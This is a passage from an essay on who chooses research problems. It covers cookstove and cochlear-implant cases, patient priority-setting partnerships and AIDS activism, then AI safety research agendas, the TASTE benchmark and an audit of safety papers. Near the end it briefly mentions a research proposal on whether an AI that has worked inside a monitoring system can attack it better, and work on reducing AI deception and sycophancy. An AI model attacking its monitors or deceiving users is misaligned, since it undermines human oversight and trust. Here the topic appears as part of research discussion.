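The main reason for promoting cleaner stoves was health, but HAPIN's health results surprised its own investigators. There were 5.67 cases of severe pneumonia per 100 infants per year in the gas group and 6.06 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant difference in birth weight or stunting. *Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass for Cooking and Effects on Blood Pressure* (Peel, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported no clear effect on the systolic blood pressure of older women in the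 same households. "People are really scratching their heads," the trial's principal investigator, Thomas Clasen, told Shetty (2025) in *Switching from Biomass to LPG Failed to Show Health Gains*.

These results do not show that smoke is harmless. The estimate for pneumonia is consistent with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of more than 40%. The infants had high vaccination rates, which may have prevented the kind of pneumonia that smoke makes more likely. Even in the households with gas, fine particle levels were well above the recommended limit. The 18-month period was also too short to learn much about diseases that develop over decades.

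But other evidence supports the result. *Exposure to Household Air Pollution From Biomass Cooking and Severe Pneumonia* (McCracken, McCollum and colleagues, 2025) compared infants by their actual smoke exposure and again found no association with severe pneumonia. It also lists earlier trials in Guatemala, Nepal, Malawi and Ghana that found no effect on childhood pneumonia or similar infections. The belief that cleaner stoves would prevent many of these infections came mostly from observational studies, in which families who cook with wood also tend to be poorer.

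Given the later evidence, the Bangladeshi women who ranked the danger of smoke below that of dirty water may have understood the risks to their children better than the people promoting the stoves did. In 2012 it would have been natural to conclude that the women were underestimating the danger of smoke, though Miller and Mobarak had already remarked that the ranking was realistic, given how contaminated the country's water was.

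Gas may still be worth having for other reasons. *Cooking With Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass and Quality of Life* (Simkovich, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in Peru that gave 90 women free gas for a year while another 90 cooked as usual. The two groups had similar quality-of-life scores at the end, but 42% of the women with gas felt financially better off than before, compared with 13% of the others. Simkovich and colleagues think the women had more time for other work because they no longer had to collect fuel. But the free gas was itself worth money, and the two groups reported similar incomes at the end, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit would remain if the women had to pay for it.

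### Cochlear implants

The beneficiaries of cookstoves are at least easy to identify. Cochlear implants are a harder case because the people who rejected them were mostly not the people who accepted them.

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals that stimulate the hearing nerve through electrodes surgically placed in the inner ear. It can give a deaf person a useful sense of sound, though not normal hearing. In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an implant for children as young as two. The National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision the following year, arguing that there was too little evidence that implants helped children who were born deaf, and that the agency had not properly consulted deaf people. Many Deaf people also objected to the idea behind the device. They saw themselves as members of a community with its own language, and they saw the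 surgery as an operation on healthy children so that they would not need to join it.

In 2000 the association softened its position, accepting implants as one option among several and respecting parents' right to choose them, but it still rejected the view that deafness is something to cure. By then implants were becoming routine. The US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders reports that about 737,000 devices had been implanted worldwide by the end of 2019, including about 65,000 in American children.

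The uptake figures mostly reflect decisions by people other than the beneficiaries who rejected the device, so they do not show that those beneficiaries were wrong and later came round. More than nine in ten deaf children in the United States have hearing parents, who have to decide about surgery while the child is too young to have an opinion. Many of the adults with implants grew up hearing and lost their hearing later. The implant addresses the problem of an adult who has gone deaf and can no longer follow a conversation with their family, but a Deaf adult who signs with family and friends may not have that problem, and for them the operation can be pointless.

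The child's case lies somewhere between these. Hearing parents are a little like designers who take themselves as the typical user, since they tend to think of deafness as losing something they rely on. But they also know that their child will grow up in a family where nobody signs yet.

Part of the 1991 objection was a claim about evidence that has since become weaker. John Niparko and colleagues followed 188 American children with implants and reported in 2010 that their spoken language had improved faster than their earlier progress predicted, especially if they had surgery early. On average, they still lagged behind hearing children. The finding does not resolve the other part of the objection, which is about whether spoken language is the right measure of how well a deaf child is doing.

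The best judges are probably people who received implants as children and are now old enough to say what they think. Alexandra Wheeler and colleagues interviewed 29 British teenagers with implants for a study published in 2007 and found them mostly positive. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and teenagers who had stopped using their implants may have been less likely to take part. People also can't know how their lives would have gone if their parents had decided differently.

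Some of the harm that Deaf critics feared comes from the advice given with the implant. Some professionals have told parents not to sign with an implanted child, so that the child concentrates on speech. If the implant then works poorly, the child may spend the most important years for learning language without full access to any. This argument concerns who controls the implant and how they use it, so a parent can accept it and still choose the implant, while also teaching the child to sign.

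### When should outsiders overrule a refusal?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. An engineer who continues a project after its beneficiaries have rejected it is not forcing anyone to do anything, but relies on the same reasoning, that the engineer understands their interests better than they do. Sometimes this is true. The three main arguments for the claim have different weaknesses.

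The simplest explanation for rejection is that people lack information. In Bangladesh, 92% of the households surveyed had never seen an improved stove, so they could hardly have known what they were turning down. Mobarak and colleagues wrote that the low value people placed on the stoves "appears suboptimal", given the health benefits that experts expected at the time.

Telling people about the dangers of smoke was clearly not enough to sell stoves in the Bangladeshi price experiment. Everyone heard the message before deciding, and very few bought one. Because nobody went without the message, the experiment cannot show whether it had any effect. The women in Miller and Mobarak's experiment expected an improved stove to reduce their risk of respiratory illness by about a third and add a year to their lives, but they still had better uses for the money. HAPIN later showed that the experts'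 own information was poorer than they had realised. Outsiders who want to overrule people on the grounds that they know more should first check how good their knowledge is, and in this case the decisive trial came decades after the first stoves.

A deeper argument is that hardship changes what people want. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen has argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little, so their satisfaction is a bad guide to how well they are doing. On this view, a woman who has cooked in smoke all her life may put up with it only because she has never had a choice.

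People surely do adapt to their circumstances, but this explanation is easy to abuse, since almost anyone who disagrees with an outsider has adapted to something. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that someone who discounts a disabled person's satisfaction as mere adaptation has usually already assumed that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. A deaf person could just as fairly say that hearing people have adapted to hearing.

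A fairer test is to give people real experience of the alternative and see whether their preferences change. The cookstove trials come close to this, and their results do not fit adaptation very well. The women in Senegal disliked their traditional stoves even though they used them every day. In India, experience with the new stove led people to use it less. The HAPIN households went back to wood when the free gas stopped, and the poorer ones were more likely to do so, which suggests they were short of money rather than used to smoke. The test is harder for deaf people, because a child cannot try growing up both with and without an implant.

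The third argument is that a refusal can harm other people. When a husband turns down a stove, someone else usually breathes the smoke, which also reaches the family's children and neighbours. This is the most persuasive of the three arguments because it does not require anyone to know a person's interests better than that person does. Strictly speaking, it is not paternalism. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), accepted harm to others as a reason to interfere.

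However, it gives engineers less authority than they might hope. If a husband is ignoring his wife's interests, the natural remedy is to let the wife decide, rather than have an engineer decide for them both. Children are different because they cannot decide, so somebody must decide for them. Deaf organisations sometimes add that implants harm the signing community by reducing its numbers. That loss is real to the people who feel it, but it seems a weak reason to decide against an operation that would benefit a particular child. A better reason to listen to deaf adults is that they know what it is like to grow up deaf, which hearing parents and most surgeons do not.

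Even when the paternalist is right about people's interests, a device does no good if nobody uses it. The chimney stove cut the cook's exposure to smoke by 47%, but at full price only 2% of households bought one, so average exposure across all households would fall by only about 1% (0.47 × 0.02). When the stoves were free, about 55% of households ended up with one. That would cut average exposure by about 26% if they all used them, but the Indian trial suggests that many would not.

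So an engineer who is sure that smoke is killing people still has good reason to find out what the cooks want. Mobarak and colleagues recommend designing stoves around features that users value, including ones unrelated to health. Miller and Mobarak mention a stove that generates enough electricity to charge a phone, which might persuade husbands. But giving people only what they ask for would not have solved the health problem either. The efficiency stove, which met the most popular wish in the survey, sold better than the chimney stove but did not make the kitchen any less smoky.

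## Does giving beneficiaries a say improve research?

The James Lind Alliance's priority setting partnerships are the best-documented attempt to let beneficiaries choose research problems. Their lists put much less emphasis on drugs than registered trials did, but a different list improves research only if someone does the research and the answer is useful. Patients have also gained influence without being invited, by protesting about AIDS trials and by building their own insulin systems.

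### How a partnership reaches its ten priorities

Each partnership covers one condition or area of care. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians runs it with help from one of the alliance's advisers. In its guidebook, the James Lind Alliance (2021) requires that patients and clinicians take part on an equal footing. Heazell, Sobolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Updating unanswered questions for stillbirth research*, give the numbers for each step of a recent British partnership:

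1. **Open survey.** In early 2025, 525 people, most of them bereaved parents or relatives, sent in 1,261 questions. The team added 24 from clinical guidelines.
2. **Sorting.** The team removed submissions that were out of scope and merged the rest into 89 questions.
3. **Checking.** Librarians searched the medical literature and found that earlier research had already answered ten, which left 79.
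4. **Public vote.** 441 people each chose up to ten questions, and the 26 most popular went forward.
5. **Workshop.** Fifteen people with experience of stillbirth and 15 professionals ranked the 26. Three questions tied for tenth place, so the final list has 12.

The workshop uses nominal group technique, in which people take turns to speak and then rank the options, so that talkative consultants have no more say than patients or relatives. Patients and clinicians sit together in small groups, and each group discusses and ranks the shortlist. A facilitator combines the rankings, and participants move to new groups, which revise the combined ranking. After up to three rounds, everyone meets to agree on the final order.

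According to Crowe and colleagues, the check in the third step removes a question only if a reliable systematic review from the past three years has settled it. In *A refresh of the top 10 research priorities in cystic fibrosis*, Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues (2023) removed only three of 59 questions. This suggests that patients and clinicians mostly ask about things nobody knows, despite early fears, which Sally Crowe recalls in *Do patients and clinicians research priorities really matter*, that the alliance would "dumb down" science. However, merged questions are also very broad, and a single review can rarely settle one.

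### What happened to the breathing-exercise question

The alliance's first partnership, on asthma, finished in 2007. One of its priorities was whether breathing exercises help. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the partnership "the subject of breathing exercises would never have been identified" as having so much support. A randomised trial followed, and its results appeared in January 2018.

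In *Physiotherapy breathing retraining for asthma* (2018), Bruton, Lee and colleagues assigned 655 adults to learn breathing exercises from a physiotherapist, learn them from a DVD and booklet, or continue their usual care. After a year, the researchers compared quality of life on a scale from 1 to 7. *Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma*, a systematic review, reports gains over usual care of 0.28 points for the DVD group and 0.24 for the physiotherapist group. The exercises had little effect on lung function.

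Those gains are small. Researchers usually count a change of 0.5 points in one patient as important. But an average gain of 0.28 could still include important changes for some patients, for example if half gained 0.56 points and the rest gained nothing. A later trial with 193 patients found a similar benefit.

The comparison between the DVD and the physiotherapist may be the most useful result, because the National Health Service has too few physiotherapists with the right skills to teach everyone in person. According to *One year later*, the research group went on to offer the exercises free online, and British guidelines recommend breathing retraining. People with asthma can now use the answer to a question that patients and clinicians asked. It is less certain that the trial needed the partnership. The evidence that it did comes mainly from Holgate, who was one of the trial's authors.

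### How many priorities led to research?

The asthma question did better than most. Tatum's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, followed up 525 priorities from the partnerships' lists. Only 17%, or about 89, had led to funded research. The share rises to 45% if it also includes priorities that led to steps such as a funder's brief inviting proposals.

Neither figure measures the partnerships' influence. Some of the 89 would probably have been funded anyway, and newer lists have had little time to attract funding. The priorities most likely to be funded ranked high on their lists. They also tended to be about evaluating treatments and to specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, as a trial protocol would. It makes sense for funders to choose such priorities, but doing so favours questions that researchers already know how to handle.

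Funding a question doesn't guarantee an answer. In *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*, Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues (2026) looked for answers to the 83 questions from a partnership that reported in 2015. Systematic reviews had partly answered 20 and fully answered none. The top priority, care outside working hours, had received £1.6 million across 11 grants, yet it still ranked ninth on a new partnership's list. The field also received just 0.23% of British spending on health research in 2022, so even a perfect list of priorities could have influenced little spending.

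Priority setting has gone better in cystic fibrosis. Rowbotham and colleagues report that at least £23 million of British funding followed the first list of ten priorities. The top question, how to simplify patients' treatment, led directly to CF STORM, a trial of whether people taking newer drugs can stop some of their inhaled medicines. Four of the ten priorities were still on the list five years later.

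Lyme disease is at the other extreme. Doctors and patients disagree about whether a chronic form exists and how to treat it, and the patient organisation that led the partnership could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) found that seven years later no British study had addressed any of the priorities. Their interviews with 20 people suggest that priorities also stall for lack of planning. A priority is often a broad theme, and someone has to turn it into a study and find a funder whose remit it fits, but many partnerships had made no plans for that work.

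A list made without patients had a much higher success rate. In 2015 a network of researchers in children's emergency medicine set research priorities by surveying its own members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that the network's studies have since addressed most of those priorities. The members could do the research themselves, and they probably chose questions they could answer. Patients can't commission a trial, so they have to persuade people who had planned other work to study their priorities.

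Funders can also change what researchers study by choosing the questions themselves. Crowe and colleagues cite a comparison of British trials funded between 1980 and 2002. The trials that researchers proposed and the Medical Research Council or charities funded were mainly about drugs, cancer and heart disease, while those that health departments commissioned on questions they had chosen covered many more treatments and conditions.

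### How AIDS activists changed the trials

People with AIDS in the 1980s had little time, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). The first large trial of the drug AZT gave some patients a placebo. It ended ahead of schedule in 1986, after 19 people on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. In later trials, some participants had their capsules analysed to find out what they were taking, or shared pills so that everyone got some of the drug.

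AIDS activists from groups such as ACT UP learned enough virology and statistics to argue with the investigators running drug trials. They objected to placebos where a treatment already existed, and to rules that excluded people who took other medicines. These exclusions were meant to produce clean results, but they gave desperate patients a reason to lie about what they were taking. Some government statisticians agreed that trials should admit patients more like the ones doctors would treat in practice. By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees that planned government trials.

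AIDS activists also changed which questions researchers asked. Government research focused on attacking the virus, but many patients were dying of a form of pneumonia that doctors might be able to prevent. In 1987 activists asked Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, to recommend preventive treatment with a cheap antibiotic. He declined because there was no trial evidence in AIDS patients. Community doctors and patient groups in San Francisco and New York then tested another drug, inhaled pentamidine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1989 based on their data. A later trial found that the cheap antibiotic worked even better.

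This is good evidence that beneficiaries can spot an important and tractable problem that researchers have neglected. The activists' judgement about methods was less reliable. Many had pressed the FDA to approve drugs that raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, without waiting for data on survival. In 1993 the Concorde trial, with about 1,750 participants, found that starting AZT early raised the counts but did not help people live longer. Some activists changed their minds and asked for larger, slower trials, which others opposed.

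### Patients who built their own insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose, which they may sleep through. Dana Lewis, an American with the condition, could not rely on her glucose monitor's alarm to wake her. In 2013 she and Scott Leibrand wrote software to make the alarm louder and predict her glucose levels. They then connected the software to her insulin pump, using a security flaw in older pumps that let a computer send commands to the pump.

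The resulting system takes a glucose reading every five minutes, predicts where the level is heading, and adjusts the flow of insulin. Lewis, Leibrand and the programmer Ben West published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS, for others to build at their own risk. The FDA did not approve a comparable commercial system until September 2016. In 2019 it warned patients against unauthorised systems after someone using one received an overdose of insulin.

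The early users were enthusiasts, and their good results might have come more from their skill than from the software. Mercedes Burnside and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in New Zealand, reported in 2022. They assigned 44 children and adults to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and glucose sensor without automation. After six months, the open-source group spent 71% of the day in the target glucose range, compared with 55% for the other group. After adjusting for differences at the start, the gap was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

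The trial shows that a patient-built system works well, but not that it beats a commercial one, because the comparison group had no automation. The patients also hadn't discovered a neglected problem, since engineers had been working on automated insulin delivery for decades. Lewis and the others contributed impatience and an exact knowledge of what went wrong at night. The quiet alarm is perhaps the better example of problem selection, since it mattered a great deal to Lewis and her monitor's manufacturer had not fixed it.

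### What studies of involvement measure

The best-known meta-analysis, *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (Crocker et al., 2018), pooled 19 studies of enrolment and found that involving patients or the public raised the odds of someone joining a trial by 16% (95% confidence interval 1% to 34%). If 30 out of every 100 people invited would have joined without involvement, about 33 would join with it.

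The effect seemed much larger when the people involved had the condition themselves (an odds ratio of 3.14, against 1.07 when they did not). Crocker and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. Some projects also changed other things at the same time, so involvement may not explain the whole effect. Only five studies measured whether participants stayed to the end, too few to draw a conclusion.

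Enrolment measures how well a study runs, but it is weak evidence of whether the study's question was worth asking. Faster recruitment is useful because many trials fail to find enough participants. However, if patients rewrote the invitation to a trial of sign-language gloves, the trial might recruit on schedule, but the gloves would still not record the facial expressions that are part of sign-language grammar.

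Getting such evidence would require letting beneficiaries help choose the problems in some randomly selected places and not in others. Antoine Boivin and colleagues did something close to this in Quebec, though for improvements to health care rather than research. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (2014) reports a trial in six communities. Professionals choosing alone favoured the technical quality of care for single diseases, but when patients took part, the priorities shifted towards access to primary care, support for self-care, and a say for patients in clinical decisions. The trial shows that involvement changes what people choose, but the researchers did not track patients' health to see whether the changed priorities were better.

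### Which objections hold up?

Of the usual objections to involvement, the charge that it is tokenistic has good support. Staley and Crowe (2019) warn in *More than a Top 10* that funders and researchers may use a partnership's priorities to justify what they already planned to do. This is easy when a priority is as broad as "effective and kinder treatments" for childhood cancer. Bish and colleagues examined 452 childhood cancer grants and found that only 7% of the abstracts mentioned involving patients or families, or about 25% when laboratory studies were left out. Some researchers may have involved people without saying so in a short abstract, but this is unlikely to account for most of the abstracts that don't mention involvement.

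Involving beneficiaries adds cost and delay, but both look minor. In Boivin and colleagues' trial, involving patients made setting priorities 17% more expensive and made agreement take 10% longer. A full partnership takes longer. The one on cystic fibrosis lasted 13 months and the one on palliative care lasted 21. That is too long to wait in an epidemic, but for a chronic disease it is a small part of the decade or so that can pass between a question and a trial result, and one list of priorities can serve many studies.

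The evidence also supports the worry that a few people can end up speaking for everyone, although they are not always the organised patient groups that critics have in mind. In Hudson and colleagues' survey of 626 people, pain relief was the top priority for palliative care, but after a workshop of 20 people it came 22nd out of 24. Eleven of the participants were health and social care professionals, nine were carers or bereaved relatives, and none was living with a serious life-limiting illness. They may have had good reasons for moving pain relief so far down, but it is hard to be confident in such a large change to a ranking of dying people's needs when no dying people took part. A separate group of patients, carers and relatives got all 24 priorities publicised instead of the usual ten, partly so that funders would still see the question about pain.

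Voting also works against small groups. In the stillbirth partnership, a question needed the support of at least 20% of respondents to reach the workshop, so one that mattered only to 4% of them would have failed. About 3% of the people who answered the first survey were Asian and 4% were Black, while those groups account for 19% and 11% of British stillbirths. Two questions about ethnic inequalities still made the final list despite the low turnout. Epstein describes a similar difficulty among AIDS activists. The most influential were often well-educated white gay men, and as they became more expert they grew apart from other activists and from patients who were not activists.

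The last objection is that nobody asked for some of the best research. In 1985, nobody with AIDS could have asked for a protease inhibitor, because scientists had not yet worked out the structure of the enzyme it blocks. A decade later, these drugs helped turn HIV into a manageable infection. Researchers dispute how often important work starts without a request. In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced the research behind ten major advances in heart and lung medicine and judged that 41% of the essential papers had no clinical aim when written. Jonathan Grant and colleagues could not reproduce the method in 2003. In their own analysis of advances in newborn care, they put the share of basic research at 2% to 21%.

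Even the lower figures are a good reason not to require a beneficiary's request for every project, but they don't justify excluding beneficiaries, because organised patients have often supported basic science themselves. Some of the AIDS activists campaigned for more of it in the 1990s. In cystic fibrosis, an American charity founded by patients' families helped pay for the laboratory screening that led to modulators, drugs that correct the faulty protein behind the disease. Those drugs made it possible to address the patients' own top priority. *Future therapies for cystic fibrosis* reports that in SIMPLIFY, another trial of reducing treatment, people could stop either of two inhaled medicines without doing worse in the short term.

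## Who chooses the problems in AI safety research, and by what standard?

AI safety research tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or goals their developers did not intend. Its intended beneficiaries are almost everyone, including people who never use AI and people not yet born. Unlike patients with cystic fibrosis, they can't easily find each other or the researchers whose work is meant to help them, and hardly any of them help choose the problems. Researchers, their mentors, AI companies and a small number of funders choose most of the problems, and they rely heavily on research taste.

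### Where the agenda came from

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a very capable AI might threaten human survival. In 2016 six researchers turned such worries into a technical programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its five problems were avoiding harmful side effects, stopping systems from gaming their rewards, supervising work that people cannot easily check, exploring safely, and staying reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Roytburg and Miller see three of today's main lines of work as descendants of that list: alignment (making AI pursue the intended goals), control (limiting the damage a misbehaving system can do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

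Newcomers encounter this agenda through a fairly small set of institutions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points them to two mentoring programmes, MATS and SPAR, and names four funders: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute. Other funders exist, but a researcher whose idea appeals to none of these four cannot get a good part of the available money.

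### How researchers learn taste

The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers "towards productive lines of inquiry". The definition does not specify what the inquiry should produce or for whom.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, gives practical advice on acquiring taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021). He explains that taste is hard to learn because properly testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. His exercises provide quicker but noisier feedback. In the first, the researcher lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings they disagree about. In others, the researcher watches what happens when someone else tries one of the researcher's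 ideas, asks colleagues how they pick problems, or reads the history of science.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses "taste" more broadly in *How I Think About My Research Process*, where it also covers later decisions, such as which odd result to follow up and which experiment would settle a question. He compares learning taste to training a neural network on too little data. Mentors can supply extra examples, and he suggests that students predict a mentor's answer before asking, then examine any answer that surprises them. He expects people to improve fairly quickly at designing experiments, because the results arrive within days, but much more slowly at choosing problems.

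This is sensible advice, and Olah acknowledges that a mentor's rating is only a proxy. But a student who learns to predict a mentor's ratings also learns the mentor's mistakes. In most fields, both eventually discover those mistakes from the results of their work. In AI safety they may never find out, because some of the research is meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, and if those disasters never happen, it will be hard to tell whether the research was the reason.

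Olah's last exercise addresses part of this difficulty by asking researchers how their community's taste has been wrong in recent years, what the best version of a rival school's view would be, and whether their problems fit their goals. He also reports dissent from the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who told him that most of his own errors came from listening to mentors' criticism. Olah replied with a warning about survivorship bias. Still, all of the exercises rely on researchers or their books, and none involves talking to the people the research is for.

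Mentors' taste also affects who enters the field. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places on MATS's summer 2026 fellowship, and 393 of them took an optional test that asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of the results, reports that mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom one. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. A selection test is meant to predict whom mentors want, and this one does so modestly well, but its scores have not been compared with how useful anyone's later research was.

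### What the TASTE benchmark measures

Some researchers think AI will have to do much of the safety research itself for that research to keep pace with AI development. AI would then need to tell good proposals from poor ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability by checking whether AI models prefer the same proposals as experienced safety researchers. It treats human agreement as the standard because there is no independent record of which proposals are best.

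The team started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the research group Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 questions. One proposal would test whether an AI that has worked inside a monitoring system can attack it more successfully than an AI that has only read the system's specification.

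Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals that the same rater had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both judgements. They limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

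The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the raters on 60% of the pairs. Every other model scored close enough to 50%, the score expected from guessing, that chance could explain the difference. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the original rater agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time.

The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had worked alone. Another calculated that the raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It did worse on the other 18, where models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions said to ignore this.

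Experienced safety researchers seem to share less taste in research proposals than the benchmark's name suggests. Baig and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons before discussion, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only when a rater felt strongly confident after a discussion, and 77% only in the final selection of pairs. Using recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and 21% to weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. One rater supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs and three raters supplied it for 79, though others checked their answers.

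### What would an automated judge leave out?

A model with a perfect score on TASTE would be good at predicting these researchers' preferences, but their preferred research might still not help anyone. The selection model used earlier for engineers makes the difference clearer. Let *r* be the correlation between researchers' estimates of a problem's benefit and its true benefit, and let *s* be the correlation between an AI's estimates and the researchers'. If the AI knows nothing about the benefit except what it has learned from the researchers, then:

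correlation of the AI's estimates with true benefit = *r* × *s*

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, so the AI's correlation with true benefit is 0.3. The AI can still be useful because it can screen many more problems than researchers can. Researchers choosing from 20 problems would gain 0.5 × 1.87 = 0.94 standard deviations over a random choice, while the AI choosing from 1,000 would gain 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97.

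However, training the AI to imitate researchers better can raise *s* no higher than 1, at which point the AI judges each problem exactly as well as they do. If they overlook something that wheelchair users or hospital patients could have told them, so will the AI. An AI that had learned about those people from another source might disagree with the researchers for a good reason, and TASTE would count the disagreement as an error.

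Some of the choices behind TASTE also favour familiar problems. Baig and colleagues cut 20 candidate proposals per question to three by favouring those most similar to the 93 human ones, which they say improved quality but reduced novelty. A problem unlike anything the three organisations had suggested was therefore less likely to reach the raters. The filters for confidence and score gap then removed many contested comparisons, presumably including some in which researchers disagreed about what matters.

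Raters were instructed to imagine themselves as mentors on a four-month fellowship, with $15,000 a month for computing. They were to look for research that "makes Transformative AI go well" and give the top score to an idea worthy of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher. The written instructions included no question about who would use the results or bear their effects.

These choices are reasonable for a reliable test but would be poor rules for setting a research agenda. Baig and colleagues offer TASTE only as a test of methods for improving models' judgement. Still, one of its creators expects AI companies to try different training methods and keep those that score well on such benchmarks. A few raters' preferences could then influence what many models recommend.

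Relying on the same automated judge could also make research less varied. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that science has benefited from thousands of researchers following their own curiosity, and that large AI-driven programmes will make questions outside their agendas slower to study and harder to fund. Its main example is Genesis, a US government science programme, so applying the argument to AI safety is speculative. But the low agreement among human raters does give a good idea rejected by one mentor a fair chance with the next, and the idea would lose that chance if every mentor consulted the same model.

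People still choose most of the problems that automated researchers work on. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks measured the agents' success. Anthropic, where the work took place, cautions that evaluations of this kind are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". If agents make the fastest progress where a benchmark already exists, research will be easiest on problems that somebody has already found a way to score.

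### What safety researchers publish

Human researchers already favour problems they can score automatically. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers came from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

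| Share of papers that… | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with harm to Black people. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, but none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the field separates "catastrophe" from "bias" according to who gets hurt, with little regard for how severe the harm is.

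The last row of the table is weak evidence for this, because the definitions produce much of the contrast. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so naturally most ethics papers mention such harms. They defined safety more narrowly, based on the dangers that would trigger extra safeguards under leading AI companies' policies, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The language model also had instructions not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper on keeping AI from helping terrorists make a virus could therefore count as mentioning no harm to anyone.

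Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics, and they looked for evidence that doesn't depend on those labels. The most telling evidence comes from papers on the harms of safety techniques themselves. Researchers found that toxic-language filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training can harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. Each abstract described the harm in the vocabulary of ethics, so a filter developer who reads only safety papers could easily miss this work.

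The figures on methods are more reliable, because the definition of safety doesn't rule out studying people. The share of safety papers that studied people is low even without the 761 on interpretability, which have little reason to involve anyone. If all of the roughly 24 papers that studied people came from the other 1,421, they would make up only 1.7% of those. Some of the gap between safety and ethics papers may come from the choice of conference. About a third of the ethics papers and 3% of the safety papers appeared at three specialist ethics conferences, where interviews and audits are probably more welcome.

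The language model also made mistakes. Silva and Oduro re-ran samples with a second model, and where the two models disagreed, one of the authors decided the label, siding with the original in 96 of 131 cases. Such errors might raise the 1.1% figure to 2%, but are unlikely to bring it near 10%.

In the audit, only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, while 72% were about interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, or alignment training. Silva and Oduro point out that the catastrophes used to justify the field are nearly absent from its conference papers. That is partly because each paper was assigned only one main topic, so a study of how to detect deception by looking inside a model might count as interpretability. The count also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where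 much safety research appears. And interpretability research could help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one, just as cell biology can lead to a gentler cancer treatment.

### Why so few safety researchers study people

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about "human research", meaning any study that collects data directly from people. In every discipline compared, researchers wanted to do more human research than they were doing.

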